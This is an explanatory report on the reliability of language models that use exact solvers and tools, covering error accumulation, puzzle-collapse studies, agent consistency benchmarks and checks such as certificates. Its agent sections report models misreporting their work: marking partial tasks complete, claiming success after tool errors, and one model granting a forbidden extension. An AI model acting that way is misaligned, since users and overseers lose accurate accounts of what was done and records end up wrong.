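| 250 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.875 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.875 |
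| 2,000 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.875 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

If errors accumulate in this way, working in text is more accurate than using the tool up to about 470 steps, instead of 134. Accuracy in text stays close to perfect at first and then falls quickly as problems get longer, so a user who tries only short problems gets little warning.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula closely matched most of their results, but it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. The fit supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the explanation, since other mechanisms could produce a similar shape.

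### A small change in the input can change the whole answer

A solver can turn a tiny error in its input into a completely different answer. Take the original six roads and let the street from C to B take w minutes instead of 1. The route A-C-B-D-E then takes 10 + w minutes, while A-B-D-E takes 12 and A-C-D-E takes 13. The best time is:

T(w) = min(10 + w, 12)

| Time from C to B | Quickest route | Total |
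|---|---|---|
| 1.9 minutes | A-C-B-D-E | 11.9 minutes |
| 2.0 minutes | A-C-B-D-E and A-B-D-E tie | 12 minutes |
| 2.1 minutes | A-B-D-E | 12 minutes |

As w passes 2, the best time hardly changes, but the driver gets a different route.

If the driver cares only about time, this jump does little harm. Suppose the input errors change any route's total time by at most e minutes. At worst, the solver underestimates its chosen route by e and overestimates the best one by e, so its choice is at most 2e minutes slower than the best. The jump matters more if something else depends on the route, such as picking up a passenger waiting at C.

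The time itself can jump when an input decides whether a road is available. Suppose the road from B to D has a height limit of 3 metres, and the model enters a van's height as 3.1 metres instead of 2.9. The solver can no longer use that road, and the best time rises from 11 minutes to 13. If the model leaves out the road from D to E, the only road into E, the solver has no route to E.

These jumps follow from the arithmetic of the example. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often small input errors cause them in practice.

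### When a precondition fails

Dijkstra's algorithm requires every road to have a value of zero or more. Travel times are never negative, but other quantities may be. An electric car can recover energy going downhill, so finding the route that uses the least energy can involve negative values.

Suppose the road from A to B uses 2 units, the road from A to C uses 3, and the road from C to B recovers 2, which the model enters as −2. The best route from A to B goes through C and uses 3 − 2 = 1 unit. The algorithm settles A first, then compares B at 2 with C at 3. It permanently settles B at 2 before it examines the road from C, so it returns 2 instead of 1.

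The same network can cause a reported error or a silent failure, depending on the software and how the model calls it. NetworkX's basic Dijkstra routine raises an error if it finds a shorter path to a junction it has already settled, and the error message suggests negative weights as a possible cause. If the caller asks for the distance to every junction, the routine examines C and raises this error. If the caller names B as the goal, the routine stops as soon as it settles B and incorrectly returns 2. These outcomes follow from the order of steps in the code, which doesn't show how often they occur.

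The Bellman-Ford algorithm handles negative values, as long as no loop lowers the total each time around. On a map with 10,000 junctions and 20,000 roads, it can take on the order of 200 million steps (junctions times roads), compared to about 400,000 for Dijkstra's algorithm. A developer who needs speed has good reason to prefer Dijkstra's algorithm, but with even one negative value among thousands, it is no longer guaranteed to find the route with the lowest total.

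### Running out of time or memory

Many solvers take much longer with each item added to a problem. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method for the touring problem that takes on the order of n²·2ⁿ steps for n stops. The table shows roughly how long that takes at 100 million steps per second.

| Stops | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420 million | 4 seconds |
| 25 | 21 billion | 3.5 minutes |
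| 26 | 45 billion | 7.6 minutes |
| 30 | 970 billion | 2.7 hours |

If the system stops every program after five minutes, a tour with 25 stops always succeeds and one with 26 always fails. The method also stores about n·2ⁿ intermediate results for n stops, so a small computer may run out of memory before it reaches the time limit.

Difficulty can also rise sharply while the number of items stays the same. A standard example is random 3-SAT, in which a solver looks for true and false values that satisfy many randomly chosen conditions, each involving three variables. In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque reported that the hardest cases have about 4.3 conditions per variable. Nearly every case with far fewer conditions has a solution that is easy to find, and the solver soon reaches a contradiction when there are far more. Near that ratio, about half of the cases have a solution,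 and the solver may have to search for a long time to determine whether a given case has one.

Random problems with 200 variables are hardest at about 860 conditions. Similarly, adding a few requirements to a hospital rota could turn a problem that takes a second to solve into one that never finishes, even with the same staff and shifts. Real problems aren't random, though, so they may be hardest at a different point, and some have no clear peak.

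Failures from resource limits are well documented. Such limits were the main reason programs did worse on GraphGym's largest graphs, and a smaller allowance of tool calls sharply lowered some scores in *MathConstraint*. A system can at least report this kind of failure easily.

### One faulty program, many wrong answers

A developer can have a model write one program for a type of problem and reuse it on new data. This saves money, but every result then depends on the same program.

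Suppose a generated program is correct with probability 0.9, there are 1,000 cases, and a faulty program fails on every case. If the model writes a separate program for each case and the faults are independent, about 900 answers will be right, and the total will rarely fall outside 880 to 920. If the model writes one program for all the cases, the expected number of right answers is still 900, but the actual number is either 1,000 or 0.

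CP-SynC-XL shows this clustering because each program had to solve many instances of its problem. With OR-Tools, most of the answers that broke a requirement came from a dozen of the 100 problems.

A program can also contain a threshold of its own. GPT-5.3-Codex's packing program stopped packing properly above 34 squares, so a developer who checked it on 20 might have seen nothing wrong. However, a single repair fixes every case.

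### When the tool changes or goes down

Koplow and colleagues tested how models perform after losing a tool partway through a task. Two small Qwen3 models first used code to find the next term of a hidden logical formula. The researchers then turned off code execution and asked for the following term. The models could still see their working program and its output, and could revise their answer three times, but they were right in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than guessing.

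The same study had a small outage in its hardest test, where 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 requests with code failed, even after retries, because the server was overloaded. The model got 44 of the other 46 right, so it succeeded on 96% of completed requests but only 88% of all requests.

Average accuracy can hide how abrupt an outage is. In the illustration, a tool that is down 1% of the time lowers overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, but the outage affects every user at once. If the system switches to unaided reasoning without notifying users, they still get answers, but accuracy on 1,000-step problems drops from 0.875 to 0.37.

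A change in the tool can be harder to notice than an outage. When Kraishan renamed a tool's input, the tool rejected the call and returned an error. But if a developer changes shortest_path to return seconds instead of minutes, the payload for the original roads contains 660 instead of 11, and the tool returns no error. A model might notice that 660 minutes is far too long for the trip, but for many tasks it wouldn't know roughly what answer to expect. This case is an inference from the example, not a measured result.

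### Models without tools can collapse too

The best-known evidence of sudden failure comes from models that had no tools. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The other two puzzles involve ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

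Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Close to that point, the models began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

A constant error rate per step doesn't explain these results well. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10 disks. It solved the 31-move version almost perfectly, but failed a river crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

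The study drew strong criticism. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that it measured limits on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. When Lawsen asked four models for a short program that solves 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, although he ran too few trials for a firm result. He also pointed out that models lost points on river puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people. Researchers at Pfizer, whose commentary The Decoder covered, similarly blamed the test conditions, which required models to work without tools.

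Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They point out that the collapse comes at much smaller sizes in both puzzles. With 8 disks, models typically went wrong around move 40, long before they could run out of tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models failed before reaching the token limit and suggests that they cut long answers short, but that doesn't explain an illegal move early in the solution.

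Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both complaints with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to avoid long outputs, but the model still failed at around 8 disks. It easily solved solvable river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

The hardest river puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that held three, which put them at the edge of what is solvable. As in random 3-SAT, difficulty depended more on how tight the constraints were than on size. The critics were therefore right about the river puzzle, but output limits don't explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

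Unaided models can fail silently as well. In one case from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B attempted a 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, continued for another 40 steps and then reported that all the disks had reached the last peg.

### A few hard steps can stop a model completely

Steady errors need not lead to collapse, because a system can check each step by voting. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made a separate call to a language model for every move of the Tower of Hanoi. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors agree on the same wrong move, the vote picks the right move with probability:

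pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a model working alone would almost certainly fail within a few hundred moves. Requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in 100 million and raises the chance of completing a million moves without an error to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues used this method to solve a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

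The method breaks down if the model is usually wrong about a step. If the model picks the right move 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers that chance to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checker Jumping. They gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, the solution strategy. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step. On larger Checker Jumping puzzles, both models made almost no errors on most steps but got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

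A model can get nearly every step right and still never finish a puzzle if it consistently gets one step wrong. A slightly larger puzzle may be the first to contain such a step. The hard steps were mostly different for each model, so they probably reflect the models more than the puzzle.

As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé have the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagree, so that it can notice when a move leads to trouble. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, whereas it failed beyond 11 when it handled each step in isolation.

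### What happened when the puzzles came with Python

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested four models on Apple's puzzles, with and without an interpreter to run Python programs the models wrote. Without tools, none solved any puzzle of size 9 or larger. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded with Python. These scores did not change across the six puzzle sizes, from 3 to 13.

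| Model | Tower of Hanoi | Checker Jumping | River crossing | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The models stopped collapsing on the Tower of Hanoi when they could use Python, but only because an interpreter ran their programs. When they worked through their own code in text, they again failed with 9 or more disks. This fits Tong and colleagues' finding that writing code adds little unless a computer runs it.

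The identical scores across sizes seem to come from reusing programs. If two of Qwen 3's five programs for the blocks puzzle were correct, they would solve every size, and the other three would solve none. This is an inference from the scores, since Song and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

All four models scored zero on Checker Jumping at every size, with or without Python. A simple search program solves the puzzle with three pieces on each side almost instantly, so the failures with Python probably come from how the models wrote the rules or the moves.

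DeepSeek-R1's river crossing result is doubtful. Song and colleagues say they used Apple's boat sizes, but with a three-person boat, the puzzles with 7 or more pairs have no solution. Either the boat was larger or the checker accepted invalid answers.

Shojaee and colleagues object to using tools in these tests because they want to know whether a model can reason, and code that solves the puzzles is probably in its training data. They also doubt that a model can be trusted to write complex programs if it can't follow a long series of steps. The objection is fair if the question is what a model can do by itself. But someone who needs a working route cares whether the whole system returns a correct one, as it did on the Tower of Hanoi.

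### Where newer models stand

Newer models can still collapse without tools. In Koplow and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 failed almost every case with 127 known terms. With 255 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol was right once in 100 attempts, and Opus 4.8 was never right. Every request finished, so failed requests can't explain the drop. With code, both models were right in more than 95% of the cases they completed.

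The point of collapse seems to have moved. The models Apple tested failed at Checker Jumping with 4 pieces on each side, which takes 24 moves. GPT-5.2 had its hardest steps at 15 pieces on each side, which takes 255 moves. But Pushkin and Abbé gave GPT-5.2 the strategy and asked for one move at a time, so the two results are not directly comparable. A user may find that a newer model handles every problem the old one failed, and still not know where the new model's limit is.

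### Brittleness in expert systems

People often made the same complaint in the 1980s about expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules taken from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections.

In 1984, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called such programs brittle. He meant they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind, and usually could not detect when a problem was beyond their limits. For a patient with cholera, he wrote, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN's rules covered which drugs kill which bacteria, but not how quickly the disease could kill the patient.

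In the mid-1980s, Douglas Lenat and colleagues began the Cyc project to address this problem. They planned to write down a vast store of everyday knowledge that a program could use when its specialist rules didn't cover a situation.

A solver is brittle in McCarthy's sense, because it has no information beyond its formalisation. The language model that writes the problem for it has much of the everyday knowledge that MYCIN lacked, such as the fact that a tall van can't pass under a low bridge. But the solver can use that knowledge only if the model includes it in the problem. If the model leaves out the bridge's height limit, the solver may route the van under the bridge.

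## Does reliability hold over long chains of calls and repeated runs?

A delivery company that needs a route may also want to book a van, change the timetable and tell the driver. A language model can do all of this by making many tool calls, choosing each one based on earlier results. Developers call such a system an agent. Each added step is another chance to fail, as with the stages of a single delegated problem. Some calls also change files or database records, so a mistake can outlast the conversation, and later steps may build on it.

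### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents can also do the same task well on one run and badly on the next. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. Over k runs:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(every run succeeds) = pᵏ

Researchers use two easily confused measures: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, at least one of eight runs is practically certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time. If each run has a 50% chance, the figures are 99.6% and 0.4%.

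The higher figure matters to a programmer who asks for several drafts and can recognise a good one, while the lower figure matters to a company whose agent processes refunds without supervision.

An agent's average success rate over many tasks doesn't determine how consistent it is. Suppose two agents average 90%. One has a 90% chance of completing each task on any run, so it completes about 43% of tasks eight times in a row. The other always completes the same nine tasks out of every ten and always fails the tenth, so it completes 90% of tasks eight times in a row. For an average of p, the expected share of tasks that succeed on all k runs lies between pᵏ and p, and measuring it requires running each task repeatedly.

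### Long tasks across many applications

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 108 tasks across 32 applications, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and databases. In one task, the agent downloads students' homework from an inbox, runs each program and records the grades in a course system. Tasks took about 20 turns on average, and a script checked the final state of the applications. Each model attempted every task three times.

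| Model | Average success | At least one of three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 43.5% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.9% | 41.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 20.1% | 27.8% | 12.0% |

These scores date from October 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show that an average can obscure inconsistency across runs, since Sonnet 4.5 completed 56 tasks at least once but only 22 every time.

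Longer tasks were generally harder, but length did not fully explain difficulty. When Li, Zhao and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by number of turns, the middle and longest groups were about equally hard, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents often failed because they stopped before looking at everything they needed.

For example, one task was to analyze pop singles for each year of the 1940s. Grok Code Fast 1 finished 1940 and marked the task complete after 66 turns, with a note that the same steps would work for the other years. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to list a software team's work items and recorded 91 of the 116.

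For most models, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. The errors may not have caused the failures, since a hard task can produce both. Across models, Li, Zhao and colleagues found no significant link between how often tools returned errors and how many tasks a model completed. They suggest that a model can learn how a tool works from its error messages. Calls to nonexistent tools seemed more harmful, and the leading models rarely made them.

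### When a finished run leaves the wrong records

In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the traveller learns at check-in that the booking's field for special requests is still empty.

ThinkingBox is a test environment for catching such failures. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A second language model plays the user, and software compares the final database with the one the task should have produced. Only 30 tasks also include a check of what the agent tells the user. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each task 20 times per model, with a fresh copy of the database each time.

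They also measured how many failures a person would have missed if they saw only the conversation and the tool calls. The table covers 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. Each row adds a condition to those in the row above.

| What the run looked like | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent declared the task done and asked nothing further | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
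| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

About two thirds of the failures therefore looked successful. These failures made up 44% of all 121,680 runs, while 34% of runs passed. If every passing run also looked successful, 56% of the runs that looked successful were wrong, and if some didn't, the share was higher. This figure depends on the mix of models, several of which failed most tasks, so a stronger agent's apparent successes would be more trustworthy.

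In 78% of the failures, at least one record had a wrong value. In 43%, the agent made a change the task did not call for, and in 25%, it left out a required change. A run could have several of these faults.

Sometimes every tool call worked and the agent still did the wrong thing. In one case, a customer whose car insurance payment was overdue asked for an extension. The insurer allowed customers like her two extensions in 12 months, and the agent looked up her history, which showed she had already had two. It granted a third and marked the request as solved.

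On average, Li, Ko and colleagues classed 10.3% of a model's failures as successful calls that made a wrong change. The true share may be higher, because they gave each failed run a single label and looked for tool problems first. In 79.9% of failures, they found a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search that the agent had not recovered from. Many of these runs still looked finished because the problem came before the last tool call.

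The test is strict, which may make agents look worse than they would in practice. Each task accepts only one final database state, so an otherwise good run can fail because of a missing tag. The simulated user also sometimes supplied information that it should not have had. An automatic review flagged 6.3% of its replies for this, but two people who checked a sample confirmed only about half of the flags. However, a run that made the right changes and then described them wrongly would still pass most tasks.

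### Carrying on after a failed command

In one recorded run, an agent reported success after its tool call returned an error. An employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for permission to make changes. The agent confirmed that his new job entitled him to it and called the tool that grants access. The tool returned an error indicating that he already had access to the panel, but the agent told him that it had updated his access and ended the conversation.

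To complete the task, the agent should have removed the read-only permission, granted the new one, checked it and recorded the change in a support ticket. In Sethi and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported timeouts and server errors honestly. The permission error was easier to misread because "already has access" can sound like the desired result.

A similar mistake destroyed a real user's files in July 2025. Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By his account, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Gupta concluded that each file had taken the same name and overwritten the one before it. Listing the folders before moving anything would have shown that the new one was missing.

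### Similar averages, different consistency

ThinkingBox runs each task 20 times, which reveals differences between models with similar average results. The table sorts the 507 tasks by how often each model passed them.

| Model | Average success | Passed every time | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
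| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Astra's and Kimi K3's average scores differ by less than one point, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed in every run. It also had more tasks that it never passed, 147 compared with 31 for Kimi K3. Astra's 20 runs all had the same outcome on about 75% of tasks, and Kimi K3's on about 20%.

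A company could find out which tasks a model like Astra handles and use it only for those. That is harder with Kimi K3, because it may succeed at almost any task on one run and fail on the next. Even 20 successes on a task don't guarantee another, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs.

Requiring consistency also changes how models compare on cost. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* divides the estimated cost of all runs separately by the number of successful runs and by the number of tasks a model passed every time. Qwen3.8-27B cost $0.18 per successful run and $24.36 per task passed every time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were $0.13 and $6.80. The estimates use list prices and leave out the cost of repairing bad records.

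### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Li, Ko and colleagues did not measure a trend over time, but their results allow a rough comparison between older and newer models.

| Older and newer model | Average success | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | 32.1% to 66.5% | 13.8% to 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 46.3% to 65.4% | 8.7% to 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra | 65.4% to 58.3% | 25.2% to 45.6% |
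| Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 | 37.7% to 57.4% | 3.2% to 13.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9% to 51.7% | 2.4% to 7.5% |

Consistency and average success have not risen together. Consistency rose by far fewer percentage points than average success for Kimi and Qwen, and by about as many for Claude. From GPT-5.4 to Astra, consistency rose by 20 points while average success fell. Microsoft later ran Claude Opus 5.5, which had a slightly higher average score than Opus 5 but passed the same number of tasks in every run as Opus 5 had.

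The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in points or relative to the starting score. Kimi's consistency rose by only 10 points, but that was a fourfold increase, while its average success rose by about half. These figures show that a better average doesn't guarantee better consistency. But they all come from one test with one set-up, so they can't settle whether agents in general are becoming reliable as fast as they are becoming capable.

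Training can directly improve a model's consistency without widening the range of tasks it can solve. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 separate tasks, rewarding a run only if it passed all the checks. On the 507 test tasks, the number the model passed in every run rose from 38 to 107, and its average score rose to 60.8%. The number it passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446.

In one of those tasks, a traveller wanted to switch to a cheaper room, and the switch needed a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the switch without approval in 15 of 20 runs. After training, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20. The training tasks shared the test's general design, so the gain may be smaller on tasks designed differently.

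### How much of this applies to exact solvers?

The gap between average success and success on every attempt is far smaller on short, precisely stated problems than on the business tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues also tested models on HumanEval+, which has 164 small programming tasks with automatic tests. GPT-5.4 averaged 93.9% and solved 88.4% of the tasks on all five attempts. Astra averaged 94.8% and solved 94.5% on all five. However, five attempts are a weaker test than 20, and the models may have seen these public problems in training.

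Giving the models a Python interpreter changed their average scores by −1.0 to +1.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that tools add little when a model already solves most problems without them.

A solver call is also safer to repeat than a change to a database. Calling shortest_path doesn't alter the road network, so a system can discard a bad answer and try again under the same conditions. Any variation between runs comes from the language model. If a program can check whether an answer is right, the chance of succeeding at least once is more relevant. But retrying won't help if the model misreads the problem in the same way every time.

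When an agent changes records, a second attempt starts from whatever the failed one left behind. ThinkingBox restores the records before every run, so its rates of at least one success overstate what retries would achieve in a real business. For example, an agent that retries a refund without checking whether the first one went through may pay the customer twice.

The poor consistency of business agents is therefore weak evidence against using a solver to find a route. It becomes much more relevant once an agent acts on that route. The solver guarantees that A-C-B-D-E is the quickest way to E, but not that the agent will succeed in booking a van. If the booking fails and the agent reports it as done, the driver will have no van even though the route is correct.

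## Which checks catch the errors that a solver cannot?

A company can check whether its agent booked a van by looking up the booking. Mistakes in the route need other checks, depending on where the mistake arose. A program that proves a route is the quickest in the entered network can't detect whether the model entered the right streets. A user who reads the list of streets may spot a wrong one, but won't notice a bug in the solver.

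The table follows a problem from the choice of tool to the reported answer. Even the checks in the third column miss some cases.

| Stage | Error | Checks that can catch it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Quickest route instead of a tour of every stop | Comparing the answer with the user's wording | Certificate |
| Formalisation | Reversed street | Plain-language restatement, second translation, comparing the answer with the wording | Certificate |
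| Formalisation | Missing constraint | The same three, but the last only if the answer breaks the constraint | Certificate |
| Formalisation | Extra constraint that rules out the best route | Restatement, second translation, brute force based on the user's wording | Certificate, checking that the route is legal |
| Formalisation | Seconds entered as minutes | Restatement, second translation | Certificate, most tests that change one number at a time |
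| Formalisation | Wrong guess about a detail the user left out | Asking the user | Any check that makes the same guess |
| Execution | Bug in the solver or in a generated program | Certificate, brute force on small cases | Restatement, second translation |
| Tool result | Unusable value with a success status | OK or FAILED declaration | Checks on the translation |
| Reported answer | Reply that contradicts the solver | Comparing the reply with the payload | Certificate |

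### A certificate for the road example

A certificate is extra output that lets anyone check a solver's answer without trusting the solver. For the original six roads, it can be the list of shortest times from A that Dijkstra's algorithm found: A 0, C 2, B 3, D 8 and E 11. A verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer, tests every road from u to v for

d(v) ≤ d(u) + w(u,v)

| Road | d(v) | d(u) + w(u,v) |
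|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| A to C | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| C to B | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| B to D | 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| C to D | 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| D to E | 11 | 8 + 3 = 11 |

All six roads pass, so each road from u to v takes at least d(v) − d(u) minutes. Along any route from A to E, these differences add up to d(E) − d(A) = 11 because the terms for the junctions in between cancel. No route can therefore take less than 11 minutes. The verifier also confirms that every road in A-C-B-D-E is in the entered network and that their times add up to 11, so no route in that network is shorter.

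This check takes one addition and one comparison per road, whatever program produced the answer. If a faulty tool returned the 12-minute route, it could not supply a valid certificate for it, because the roads on the 11-minute route limit d(E) to at most 11.

The proof doesn't require road times to be positive, so the check also catches the electric-car error, where Dijkstra's algorithm put B at 2 units and C at 3. The road from C to B recovers 2 units, so going through C reaches B for 3 − 2 = 1 unit, which is less than the 2 the algorithm gave. To use this check, a developer would have to add the times to the payload of shortest_path.

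In the reversed-street example, the table contains the same network that the model entered, so every line still passes. The certificate proves that the solution is correct for that network, but not that the model translated the original problem correctly.

Certificates for other problems have the same limit. When a SAT solver reports that a formula has no solution, it can write out a proof for a separate program to check, but the proof covers only that formula.

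### Showing the user what the solver received

A system can translate the formal problem back into plain language and ask the user to confirm it. For the reversed street, the restatement would include "One-way street from C to B, 1 minute", which a local driver could correct.

A fixed template is safer for this than a language model, which might describe the street as the user did and so hide the mistake. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that translates company policies into logic. The service shows non-experts each rule in English, using templates such as "if … then …" to avoid invented content.

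Precise restatements can help people a lot. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool for analyzing policies, the rules that decide who may use which cloud resources. The tool derives an exact description of the requests that a policy allows, then has a language model simplify it. It measures how closely the simpler version matches the policy and shows the exact one if the match is too poor. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest sub-task. Gains on easier tasks may be smaller, since people have less room to improve.

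But nobody will check 20,000 streets before each trip, so a developer can have someone review the network once and then reuse it. Each request then adds only a start, a goal and any special conditions. Similarly, AWS's service lets experts inspect and test the formal policy before the service uses it to check many answers.

### Comparing two translations

Another check has a model formalise the problem twice, in separate calls, and compares the results. If the two versions are logical formulas, a solver can search for a case in which one is true and the other false. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the roads, software can compare the two lists. If one version has the street running from C to B and the other has it running from B to C, at least one is wrong.

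*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a round trip to produce a second formal version of a rule. A model formalises the rule, translates the result back into plain language, and then formalises that text. A solver compares the two formal versions. If they differ, a model looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it, up to three times.

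The test covered 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules and used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A separate language model measured how far each back-translation had drifted from the original rule. Rules that still failed the solver's comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as rules that passed, so agreement is some evidence of a faithful translation. Targeted repair worked best when Claude looked for the faulty step, but had no advantage when GPT-5.2 did.

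A round trip can miss the reversed street. If the model enters it as C to B, an accurate back-translation describes a street from C to B, and an accurate second formalisation enters it as C to B again. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the two formalisations can match and still be wrong. A person or another program also has to compare the back-translation with the user's own words.

Two fresh translations of the original text avoid this problem, but they can still share an error. If each translation is wrong on 10 problems out of 100 and the errors are independent, both are right on about 81 problems, both are wrong on 1, and exactly one is wrong on 18. Even if the two wrong versions match, only 1 in 82 of the agreed translations is wrong, or 1.2%.

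Now suppose that the model mistranslates 8 of the 100 problems in the same way every time, and that each of the two translations also has errors on 2 other problems, with no overlap between them. The translations disagree on 4 problems and agree on 96, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate among agreed translations is 8.3%, only slightly below the original 10%.

The second case is realistic because two runs of one model have the same training and are given the same ambiguous sentence. Different models can also make the same errors, as they did on the travelling purchaser and kidney exchange problems in CP-SynC-XL.

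*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses several generators to turn written requirements into formulas about the order of events. It finds cases that the formulas treat differently and uses them to guide revisions until the generators agree. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strict sets of examples. These scores apply to unusually clear text, because the evaluation first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data for ambiguities and inconsistencies. The revisions could also lead the generators to agree on the same wrong reading.

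### Testing small cases and changing the numbers

A brute-force program tries every possible answer, which is practical only for small problems. The network with the corrected street has three routes from A to E, so a program can list them all and compare the best one with the solver's answer. This comparison works well for finding bugs in generated search code. It catches a translation error only if the brute-force program's rules come from the user's words, because a program that uses the model's list of streets will repeat any mistake in it.

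Small cases also miss faults that appear only above a certain size, like the one in GPT-5.3-Codex's packing program.

Some systems test a logical formalisation with concrete examples, as in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025). Others, such as *VeriSimpl* (2026), have the solver construct simplified questions about an optimisation problem instead of relying on a language model to write the tests.

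A developer can also test a formalisation without knowing any right answers. Suppose a model writes a formalisation that finds the slowest route on the corrected network instead of the quickest. The solver returns 16 minutes. If the developer removes the street from B to C, the solver returns 13. Removing a street can never make the quickest trip quicker, so the formalisation must be wrong.

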